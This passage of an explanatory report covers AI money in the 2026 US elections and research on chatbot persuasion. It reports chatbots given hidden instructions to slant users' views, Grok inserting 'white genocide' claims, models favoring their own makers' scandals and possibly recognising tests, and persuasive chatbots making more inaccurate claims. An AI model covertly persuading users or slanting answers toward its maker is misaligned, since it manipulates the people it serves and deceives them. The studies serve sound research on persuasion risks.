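The first round lacked the second step. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei to make catastrophe believable, which worked fairly well with liberals but not with conservatives. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the break-in and reported a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

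This fits Stapels and Eyssel's suggestion that ambivalent people respond to new information about a specific worry. But the August script also acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it called AI dehumanizing instead of claiming that it makes people dumber. Focus groups are also small and have no control group, so the break-in may explain only part of the result.

The first round's more important result for policy was that participants supported all six rules Engagious proposed, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign that only wants those rules may not need to persuade anyone that AI could be catastrophic. Trippenbach and colleagues' survey also supports starting with familiar harms such as job losses. Whether it is honest to lead an audience from those harms to catastrophe is a separate question.

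Engagious also tested an optimistic script, which did badly. Participants doubted its promises about health, food and the economy, and didn't see AI as a patient tutor for children. However, Engagious was looking for a message in favor of regulation, and the industry might write a better optimistic script.

Some conservative men in the groups feared, as the industry argues, that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself. Yet most of these men supported a binding international agreement, which the industry is not asking for.

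### Advertisements that left AI out

The two networks spent most of their election money on electing particular candidates, and their advertisements used whatever messages would help those candidates. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that they often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future funded one advertisement praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another promoting Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs likewise supported or criticized President Trump depending on the audience.

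Wieder gives more examples from both networks in *'I got crushed'*. One advertisement told Utah Republicans, quoting Trump, that Celeste Maloy "will never let you down". Another praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies. KION reported that a second advertisement for Gober referred to American technology investment and the race to beat China, but still didn't mention AI directly.

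Advertisements like these didn't try to change opinion on AI, so they can't show whether it is easy to change. The networks' strategists would presumably have praised AI more often if they had thought it would win votes for their candidates. Public First, whose position is closer to public opinion, had less reason to avoid the subject but often avoided it anyway, perhaps because it thought voters cared more about other things.

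### The fight over Alex Bores

The big exception was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires major AI companies to be open about their safety protocols and report safety incidents. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries nationwide, and Sledge found that $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing Bores. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) gives a higher figure for Public First's share, $15 million, which would bring the total to about $23 million.

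In this race, both networks did talk about AI. Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election* quotes Think Big's first advertisement, which accused Bores of wanting "Albany bureaucrats regulating AI", warned of lost jobs, and complained that his bill would "fail to keep people safe". Think Big also attacked Bores for past support from Sam Bankman-Fried, a crypto entrepreneur later convicted of fraud, and asked whether such people should be "shaping AI safety for our kids". Even the industry's network treated AI safety as something voters wanted. Public First presented the RAISE Act as the reason to elect him.

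Bores lost even though Public First spent at least $5 million more supporting him than Leading the Future spent opposing him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters had turned against regulation. The two networks' campaigns may have largely canceled each other out, as opposing frames often do in experiments. Without a similar district where neither network advertised, nobody can tell how many votes either one moved.

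The spending may have made AI a more prominent issue, which Leading the Future didn't want. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bores told The Intercept that it "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also concluded that industry groups had made the technology more visible to voters. The spending may also have helped the industry's opponents raise money. Public First Action had raised nearly $50 million by February, and Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group's organizers, who have an interest in saying so, credited the increase since then to a backlash against the industry's super PACs.

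### The general election

News coverage of the November results often combined AI money with money from the cryptocurrency industry, which made the AI groups' losses look much bigger than they were. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, calculated that super PACs from the two industries had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races. More than $64 million of that was crypto money spent on the Ohio Senate race. Based on White's figures for each race, AI groups spent only about $7 million of the total.

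The table shows the competitive races in which White lists AI money for or against the Republican.

| Race | AI money | Result for the Republican |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | $1 million for Mike Rogers | Lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall | Lost |
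| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques, in the primary | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary, then $612,000 against her | Lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, in the primary | Won |

Republicans lost eight of the nine races, whether AI groups supported or opposed them and whichever side of the regulation debate the money came from. The simplest explanation is that 2026 was a very good year for Democrats, who won control of Congress. They also won a Senate seat in Texas, where White lists crypto money but no AI money. Public First spent on the winning side in Colorado and the losing side in Alabama, and the Democrat won in both states.

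The industry spent more in South Carolina than on any other competitive general election race. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* puts the Leading the Future network's spending there at $5.2 million, which is higher than White's count. Some of the money came from Building the Future, a super PAC that the network had created to support candidates who favor data centers. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline" and won. The nickname may have hurt Graham, or Graham may have lost because Republicans were losing in many places. It is also possible that the advertisements helped and that Graham would have lost by more without them.

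Both networks spent much less in the general election than in the primaries. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realized how much the public disliked AI. That explanation is plausible, but it comes from critics and rivals, and the networks may have had another reason to prefer safe seats.

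### Winning seats without changing minds

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a crypto super PAC that gives money to likely winners and attacks a few opponents. This strategy may influence members of Congress without changing voters' views on AI, because a newly elected member may be grateful for the help even if it wasn't needed, and others may fear becoming the next target.

The strategy also produces high win rates. After the election, a Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that its side had won 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counted wins in all 74 races where Fairshake's candidate was the favorite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Those are crypto results, but an AI group that spends mostly on safe seats can also achieve a high win rate.

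Individual victories can be just as misleading. In a Montana Republican primary, American Mission's side spent $877,000 on advertisements for one candidate, and the opponent, Al Olszewski, lost by 30 points. To turn a tied two-way race into a 30-point win, the advertisements would have had to switch about 15 voters in every 100. The campaign advertisements that Coppock and colleagues tested moved voting intentions by less than one percentage point, so the winner would probably have won without the spending.

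In May, Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026) reported that Leading the Future had just had a string of victories in Republican primaries, and had done better in those than in Democratic ones. According to the article, the industry groups want to find allies in Congress for a national AI law and to convince voters of AI's economic benefits. The primary victories help with the first aim, but they are hardly evidence that the groups have convinced voters.

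By October, the industry's assessment was less positive. Stan reports that Altman said money from the AI industry was clearly not working in politics. Public First called the general election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Public First had an interest in saying so, and its own record was mixed, since it had spent more than half its money on Bores.

The polls show little sign that the industry achieved its second aim. Gallup's figures got worse for it between 2025 and 2026, and Quinnipiac's barely changed between March and September. Opinion might have become even more negative without Build American AI, but there is no comparison group to test this. Researchers also can't easily estimate how much advertising people saw. Bot Mutiny reports that Leading the Future's two main super PACs paid most of their expenses through a pair of Delaware corporations, which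 makes it hard to separate spending on advertising from spending on consulting. A watchdog group filed a complaint about this arrangement, and Leading the Future has defended its tactics as legal.

### Whether voters punish AI money

The polling organization Data for Progress surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had backed that candidate, according to Bot Mutiny's summary. An October headline in Common Dreams, *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026), described AI money as a greater political liability than even money from AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying group.

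The Data for Progress result probably overstates the penalty. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC campaigning for tougher AI rules, paid for the poll. Respondents also had to predict their own behavior while considering only the money. In a real election, a Republican who disapproves of AI money still has to decide whether to vote for a Democrat.

More importantly, most voters had no easy way of knowing who was behind the advertisements. Viewers couldn't tell from sponsor names like "American Mission" or "Jobs and Democracy PAC" that the money came from people or companies in the AI industry, so persuasion knowledge was little help. Some of the paid influencers, who did talk about AI, didn't make their sponsor clear either.

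Candidates can tell voters who the sponsor is, as Andrews tried to do in South Carolina. Distrust of tech money can also work against supporters of regulation. Think Big, which was funded by tech investors, attacked Bores for being backed by tech billionaires.

### Data centers on the ballot

The clearest votes on an AI issue were on local ballot measures, where no candidate or party label confused the result. Stan reports that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 measures on the day of the congressional elections. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns moved votes on ballot measures by about 3 points on average. If opinion on data centers were equally easy to move, Build American AI should have been able to win some close votes. But its campaign was less than three months old and covered whole states, so it may have reached few of the voters who had a measure on their ballot.

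Advocacy groups should not get credit for the result either, since candidates of both parties were attacking data centers in their own advertisements. Mentions of data centers in these advertisements rose from a handful in January to 62 in June and about 164 in August, according to a count published by MPR News (2026). In June, before most of that growth, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 77% of Americans were concerned about data centers raising electricity costs. Two-thirds of Democrats and half of Republicans said they would oppose a data center in their community. This suggests that candidates were mainly responding to an existing worry, although they may have strengthened it.

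Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* links opposition to data centers with concerns about electricity bills, land, water and a lack of local jobs, as well as wider fears about AI. People can see some of these effects for themselves, such as higher electricity bills, without a campaign pointing them out. The anchored view predicts that campaigns will struggle to reverse opinions based on experience, and the ballot results fit that prediction. The results are weaker evidence about attitudes toward AI in general, because someone can vote against a nearby data center and still use a chatbot every day. Places that hold such votes may also have unusually strong opposition, so the 40 defeats don't show how the rest of the country would have voted.

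## How far chatbots can move opinion

Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can answer each of a voter's objections with new evidence, at any hour and for a few cents. The companies that own the most popular chatbots also have a financial stake in AI regulation, and they could instruct their chatbots to favor the rules they want without telling anyone. Velez and Nikolovski recall that in May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Those claims were too blatant to miss, but users might not notice a chatbot that chose slightly more favorable facts whenever someone asked about AI.

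Chatbots can change minds once a conversation starts. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* describes an experiment in which about six minutes of conversation with a chatbot moved Trump supporters almost four points toward Kamala Harris, and Harris supporters more than two points toward Trump. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. According to *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), chatbots can also talk people into conspiracy theories they had been unsure about. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that chatbots are more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations.

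No experiment appears to have tested whether a chatbot can change opinions on AI risk or AI regulation, so the evidence comes from other political subjects. The closest are universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, which some people in the AI industry have explored as a response to lost jobs) and a petition against facial recognition.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence. It reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, run between December 2024 and May 2025. The experiments covered 19 AI models, including GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, and 707 political issues, from healthcare to national security. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a chatbot for an average of nine minutes.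 A control group had no persuasive conversation.

The average chatbot moved people 9.4 points toward its side, and those who had disagreed at first moved 15.2 points. These points measure how strongly people agreed, not how many changed sides. The researchers pooled the results across issues, so the averages would be weak evidence about AI regulation even if it was one of those issues.

A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion by about 10 points, compared with about 7 for a 200-word message written by the same model. Around two-fifths of the conversation's effect remained a month later. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which long conversations did no better than one basic argument. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation was more persuasive with two different models and very large samples,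 so the advantage is probably real.

They also compared several ways of making a chatbot more persuasive:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o instead of an earlier one | +3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | +2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 |
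| Information about the user | +0.4 |

For the third method, the researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the trained model chose which one to send. This raised the effect of a small, freely available chatbot model from about 6 points to 9, matching the earlier version of GPT-4o. A campaign or a foreign government could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a leading AI company's help.

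Chatbots that knew a person's initial opinion, and in some versions their age and party, were only slightly more persuasive than chatbots that didn't, so personalization mattered much less than many people fear. Chatbots that appealed to the listener's moral values or copied a canvassing method built on sympathetic listening, both well-known persuasion techniques, persuaded people less than chatbots simply told to be as persuasive as possible.

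The most persuasive chatbots gave people a lot of information. Each additional claim that a fact-checker could verify was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. This fits Zaller's model and suggests that chatbots could be especially effective at changing opinions about AI, because most people know little about it.

More persuasive chatbots tended to be less accurate. Overall, 81% of the chatbots' claims were accurate. When the researchers told the later version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by 15.9 points, with about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

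The chatbots don't seem to have persuaded people through their false claims. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Correcting a chatbot's errors might therefore leave most of its influence intact.

Telling a model to use information doesn't always make it more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave newer models the same instruction and found that it cut GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7. Companies have released several generations of models since, so these figures are a poor guide to exactly how persuasive or accurate today's chatbots are.

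### Getting people to act

A changed survey answer matters less in politics than a signature, a donation or a vote. In Battiston and colleagues' survey, few of the people who said they would sign a petition actually did.

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) report two experiments with 14,779 British adults. A chatbot urged some participants to sign a real petition with their name and email address, while others talked about a neutral subject. In the first experiment, those urged to sign were 12.8 percentage points more likely to do so than the comparison group, and in the second they were 19.7 points more likely. Opinions changed much less, with support for the petitions rising by 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment.

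The chatbots that changed opinions most weren't the ones that gained the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few conditions, a moderate correlation is still possible, but two other results also suggest that changing minds and prompting action are different tasks.

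First, giving people facts about the issue was one of the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points when the chatbot could combine all the strategies. Second, opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who did.

If this holds for AI, a chatbot could have political influence that opinion polls would miss. Many Americans already worry about AI without doing anything about it, and a chatbot could prompt them to write to a legislator even if their opinion stayed the same. The industry could also mobilize people who already like its products. One of the eight petitions opposed facial recognition, and the researchers report fairly consistent results across petitions in the first experiment. But signing took only a minute in a window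 that opened during a paid study, and attending a hearing or changing one's vote is a much bigger step.

### What it costs to persuade someone

A campaign has to find people willing to talk to its chatbot. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates what this would cost. In its first experiment, one group talked with a chatbot that argued undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition, and another watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. The chatbot and the video each raised support by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained five weeks later.

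The researchers then used that lasting effect to estimate the cost of persuading one person. Showing an online video advertisement costs about $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents per view. They assumed that an advertisement seen outside the survey would have only 1% of the effect it had in the survey, which is 0.05 points, or one person in every 2,000. Persuading one person would therefore cost 2,000 × $0.05 = $100.

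For the chatbot, they tried three ways of recruiting people and assumed that each conversation would have the full 5-point effect:

| How they recruited people | Cost per conversation | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a site for paid survey-takers | $2.39 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper only because the comparison assumes that the advertisement loses 99% of its effect outside the survey and the chatbot loses none. The researchers had asked 12 experts how much of its effect an advertisement would keep, and the median answer was 14%. At that rate, persuading someone with an advertisement would cost about $7. Even a chatbot that kept its full effect would be cheaper only if advertisements kept less than about 2% of theirs.

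That is possible, because real campaigns often have almost no effect, as Kalla and Broockman found. But the chatbot would surely lose some of its effect too. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people in their survey may be easier to persuade, or more willing to engage, than most Americans.

Reaching people is the bigger problem for a campaign. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so paying all of them would win about 5,500 votes.

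Newer chatbots are more persuasive, which lowers the cost of persuasion. In August 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le found that four newer models raised support for in-state tuition by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 points for a short campaign video. But better arguments don't reach people who never start a conversation with a chatbot.

An AI company with a popular chatbot doesn't have to recruit people to talk to it. Chen and colleagues paid about 5 cents to generate each conversation. If each conversation had a lasting effect of 5 points, a company could persuade people for about $1 each. This assumes that people who came for help with a recipe or a spreadsheet would sit through an argument about policy.

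### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Velez and Nikolovski, working with Joshua Kalla, tested what happens when a chatbot tries to persuade people during everyday use. They built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used the service normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks, ending in late September 2026.

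One group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs or AI's effect on the economy. The other two groups used the normal chatbot. At the end, people in one of these two groups each had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The researchers chose basic income to give hidden persuasion a good chance of working. It gets little attention, so many people don't have firm opinions on it, and it relates to many everyday topics. They also paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

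The hidden arguments moved opinion by only 0.034 standard deviations, while the open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a yes-or-no vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, those shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points.

Many people never saw a hidden argument. After five weeks, basic income had come up with only a third of the group. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. If the other 40% were unaffected, the effect on those who were exposed was:

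0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD

The researchers' own estimate is 0.068 standard deviations, because they counted only conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side and adjusted for such conversations in the control group. Their margin of error runs from about zero to 0.14.

Limited exposure explains only a small part of the difference between hidden and open persuasion. If it explained all of it, the average effect would have been 0.36 × 0.60, or about 0.22 SD. The actual effect was less than a sixth of that.

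One reason is that the hidden arguments were short. In a typical conversation, the sentences about basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat. Hearing the arguments more often didn't seem to make them more persuasive. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings to bring up basic income heard the arguments more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

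Timing probably matters too, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some people had last seen a hidden argument weeks before. If the conversation's effect faded as quickly as the effects in Hackenburg and Tappin's experiments, it would fall to about 0.14 SD within a month. That is still more than twice the effect on people exposed to the hidden arguments, but the gap is much smaller than in the headline figures.

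In a side test during the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions either to present social media favorably or to give a balanced view. The favorable version moved opinion by 0.168 SD compared with the balanced one, and 0.101 SD of that difference remained three weeks later.

| What people experienced | Effect (SD) |
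|---|---|
| Hidden arguments about basic income, whole group | 0.034 |
| Hidden arguments about basic income, per person exposed | about 0.057 |
| Assigned discussion of social media, hidden slant | 0.168 |
| The same, three weeks later | 0.101 |
| One open argument about basic income | 0.36 |

The experiment is also a weak test of whether people with mixed feelings are easier to move. The hidden arguments worked about equally well on people near the middle of the scale and those further out. The open conversation may have worked better on people near the middle, but that result depended on how the researchers analyzed the data. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which had 336 participants, people with moderate views also seemed easier to convince, while some with extreme views held firmly to them. Neither study separated people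 with mixed feelings from people who didn't care.

### When users ask about AI themselves

A chatbot with hidden instructions may have more opportunities to influence opinion on AI than on basic income. People using a chatbot may ask it whether AI will take their job, whether AI could become dangerous or whether the chatbot's maker can be trusted. The chatbot wouldn't have to steer the conversation to AI, so the social media test may be a better guide than the main experiment.

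This is an inference, because the available usage figures don't show how often people ask about AI. Velez and Nikolovski cite data from Anthropic for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting and about 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues of any kind. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* also reports that people mostly ask for information rather than recommendations. They could still be swayed, since a chatbot can slant an answer by choosing which facts to include.

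Suppose 0.5% of conversations were about AI's risks or regulation. Someone with ten conversations a week would have two or three of these a year. If these were spread randomly among users, about 93% would have at least one in a year. But people's interests differ. In the basic income experiment, participants heard about the subject in about 2.4 conversations on average. A random spread would have left 9% of them with none, but 40% had none. Many people would probably go a year without asking about AI policy, and those who asked most would often have the firmest opinions.

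Disagreements between AI companies could also limit chatbots' effect on national opinion. OpenAI's president and Anthropic have funded opposing sides of the fight over regulation. If the two companies' chatbots were slanted in opposite directions, their effects might partly cancel out. People who relied on only one chatbot would be less protected from its slant, and the opinions of different chatbots' users could diverge.

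A company would also risk losing customers. Users exposed to the hidden arguments rated the chatbot 0.12 SD more biased and were 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it. They didn't use it less during the experiment, but they were being paid. People might be even more suspicious of a chatbot that defended its maker against regulation, because the company's motive would be obvious.

### Slant in ordinary answers

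Some chatbots already give lenient answers about the companies that made them. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested 21 models from seven companies on 206 negative news stories about those companies. Finke and Casper asked about the stories in 25 ways, such as whether a story was accurate or how it reflected on the company's chief executive. Other AI models graded how favorable each answer was.

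Finke and Casper measured how much more favorably a company's models discussed its own scandals than other companies' scandals, after adjusting for how bad each company's scandals were and how critical each model was in general. On their scale, 0 means no favoritism, and 1 means that a model always defends its own company and always condemns the others.

| Company | Favoritism toward itself |
|---|---|
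| xAI | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek | 0.08 |
| Anthropic | 0.05 |
| OpenAI | 0.04 |
| Alibaba, Meta, Google | No clear evidence |

In one case, DeepSeek's newest model was given an account of OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data. When asked whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more, the model answered no and pointed out that OpenAI faced lawsuits over its own use of data. The answer is defensible, and a reader who saw only that conversation couldn't tell that it was part of a pattern. Finke and Casper picked this example because it was unusually favorable.

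The study can't show whether companies intended this favoritism. They may have trained their models to protect the company's reputation, or the models may have picked up a friendly view from company documents. The newest model from each of the four companies showed the least favoritism. That may be real progress, but newer models may also be better at recognizing a test. In at least 23 answers, two Claude models raised the possibility that the user was testing them.

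A chatbot can favor its maker without favoring AI in general. It may excuse its maker but criticize a competitor harshly, and someone who asks about both could end up more worried about the whole industry.

*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found evidence of a more general slant toward AI. Eleven models answered 100 questions about what to study, what career to choose, where to invest and what kind of company to start, giving five suggestions for each. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. This doesn't prove bias, since AI may be a good suggestion in many of these cases.

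The salary test is more convincing. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for AI jobs and by 3.5% for closely matched non-AI jobs. All 11 models overestimated pay by more for the AI jobs. When the researchers changed only the job title, an AI title raised the estimate by about 10%, while the real difference in pay between the matched jobs was 2.7%.

Hearing that AI offers good careers and high pay gives a person a reason to view AI favorably, but the researchers didn't ask the models about AI's dangers or how governments should regulate it. Trabelsi and colleagues do cite a survey-based study in which models expressed more positive attitudes than humans toward artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most tasks. Neither Trabelsi and colleagues nor Finke and Casper tested whether the models' answers changed anyone's opinion.

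Short AI answers can change opinions, at least right after people read them. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), Xu, Dash and colleagues showed 2,004 Americans a mock search results page about raw milk, fluoride in water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Some pages included a 100-word AI summary that mentioned only benefits or only harms.

Summaries of benefits made attitudes more favorable by 0.25 SD, and summaries of harms made them less favorable by 0.27 SD. Everything in the summaries also appeared elsewhere on the page, so the selection of facts was enough to change people's views. Only the summaries of harms had a clear effect on policy views (0.23 SD).

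Search summaries could avoid part of the exposure problem, because people see them without choosing to talk to a chatbot. But people would still have to search for the subject. Xu and colleagues also required participants to read the page and measured their opinions immediately afterward. For some outcomes, they found larger effects among people who trusted AI more. If the same is true of searches about AI, a favorable summary might mostly reassure people who already trust the technology.

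### What voters think of campaigns that use AI

A campaign that openly uses chatbots may damage its reputation. In early 2026, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name an issue they cared about (*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, 2026). Each person then read about a campaign on the other side of that issue that wanted to contact people like them, using either a human or a chatbot, to either inform or persuade them.

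People judged the chatbot less acceptable than the human by 0.58 points on a seven-point scale in the United States and 0.55 in Britain. They also thought worse of the organization behind it, by 0.55 points in the United States and 0.48 in Britain. These effects were stronger among people who saw AI as risky. An advocacy group that used chatbots to warn about AI could therefore offend the people most likely to agree with it. An AI company that used them to argue against regulation could confirm its critics' suspicions.

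Yet people were about as willing to talk to the chatbot as to the human, so they may listen to a campaign even if they disapprove of it. However, participants only imagined the contact. Many people who say they would talk to a campaign's chatbot would probably ignore it, as nearly everyone who saw Chen and colleagues' advertisements did.

Disapproval also doesn't stop a chatbot from persuading people. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the chatbot was equally persuasive whether participants knew it was an AI or thought it was human. Knowing what a chatbot is trying to do seems to protect people more than knowing that it is a chatbot. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing the intent to persuade reduced persuasion, and Orchinik and Rand's *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a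 short warning beforehand helped.

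## How to inform people about AI risk honestly

A campaign can mislead people about AI with true statements, for example by testing twenty and publishing only the three that move opinion most. Campaigners and researchers disagree about whether this is acceptable when the danger may be enormous.

### Persuade or inform

Some people think communicators should use whichever true message works best. Fenton (2024), a veteran climate campaigner, thinks the public lacks urgency about climate change partly because scientists and activists ignored basic principles of communication. Some people who worry about AI take a similar view. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that people should judge work on AI governance "by minds moved, not by clever papers". *Messages, frames and messengers* proposes sorting the British public by their values and tailoring messages about AI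 safety to each group. *We automatically change people's minds on the AI threat* (Samin, 2025) describes a chatbot built to do that.

The case for this view is practical. If AI could kill everyone, a few extra percentage points of support for safety rules may matter more than whether voters understand both sides. Opponents won't list the weaknesses in their own case, so if a campaign lists its weaknesses, the public hears only about the campaign's. Most people will also give the subject only a minute or two, and a message that short leaves nearly everything out, so campaigners might as well choose the points that persuade people.

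The opposing view is that communicators should help people judge for themselves, even if fewer end up agreeing. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin, writing about climate change, call it ethically imperative that people get the relevant science in a form they can understand and use.

One reason is that campaigners may be wrong. A message chosen for its effect could persuade people just as well if its conclusion were false, so it doesn't protect them from the campaigners' mistakes. AI companies can also use this method, since there are plenty of true statements about AI's benefits. If both sides publish only what persuades, the side that can afford more testing and advertising has the advantage. And support won with one-sided messages may disappear when people hear the opposing arguments, as it did among people with weak opinions in Chong and Druckman's Patriot Act experiment.

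Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and about which rules would help. This makes warning people about AI different from shouting "fire", a comparison campaigners might use to justify leaving out the pros and cons. Someone who shouts "fire" has usually seen smoke, and everyone agrees on what to do next.

Some advocates say that honesty and effectiveness do not conflict. Leahy and Gabe want a norm of publicly stating one's true beliefs on grave matters, and *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* argues that plain speaking is also effective. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, reports that the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year, and that 112 supported its campaign, which openly discusses extinction. That is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and lawmakers who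 accept such a briefing may already be sympathetic. Candor is also not enough to inform people, because someone can sincerely say that AI will kill everyone without mentioning that many experts disagree.

### When balance misleads

Balanced coverage can also mislead people. If a television program gives equal time to a climate scientist and someone who denies that the climate is warming, viewers may conclude that scientists are evenly split. An honest communicator has to show how strong the evidence is on each side.

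Whether to present both sides of a claim about AI depends on the claim. The evidence that chatbots sometimes state falsehoods is overwhelming, so nobody needs to present the opposing case. The evidence on whether AI will cause human extinction is far less conclusive, because it concerns systems that don't exist yet. An advocate who treats extinction as settled misleads people, and so does a company that treats chatbots' errors as a matter of opinion.

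### Five rules for communicating evidence

The best-known guidance on informing people comes from Blastland, Freeman and colleagues (2020), in *Five rules for evidence communication*, which they published in *Nature* during the COVID-19 pandemic. Their rules are:

1. Inform, not persuade. Help people reach their own decision and be open about your motives.
2. Offer balance, not false balance. Show the main benefits and harms, for example in a table, without pretending that the evidence is even.
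3. Disclose uncertainties. In January 2018, BBC News reported that UK unemployment had fallen by 3,000. The margin of error was 77,000 either way, so unemployment might well have risen.
4. State the quality of the evidence, including where the data came from.
5. Inoculate against misinformation, by warning people about misleading claims before they meet them.

The rules are based partly on research showing that people trust communicators who seem expert, honest and well-intentioned. Scientists who seem more interested in persuading than informing may lose that trust.

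Blastland and colleagues also recommend an approach John Krebs used when he ran the UK's Food Standards Agency. He told people what the agency knew, what it didn't know, what it was doing to find out, what they could do to be safe in the meantime, and that the advice would change. A government agency could describe a newly discovered danger from AI in the same way.

Blastland and colleagues don't intend these rules for everyone. They accept that some researchers may become advocates, and ask only that they choose this consciously. They also admit that success is hard to measure when the aim isn't to change beliefs or behavior. One possible measure is whether readers can afterward state the best argument against the communicator's own view.

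### What admitting uncertainty costs

Many communicators worry that people will stop trusting them if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020).

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a figure about unemployment, tigers or global temperature. Some saw only the figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. They then rated their trust on seven-point scales:

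| What people saw | Trust in the figure | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a vague statement of uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

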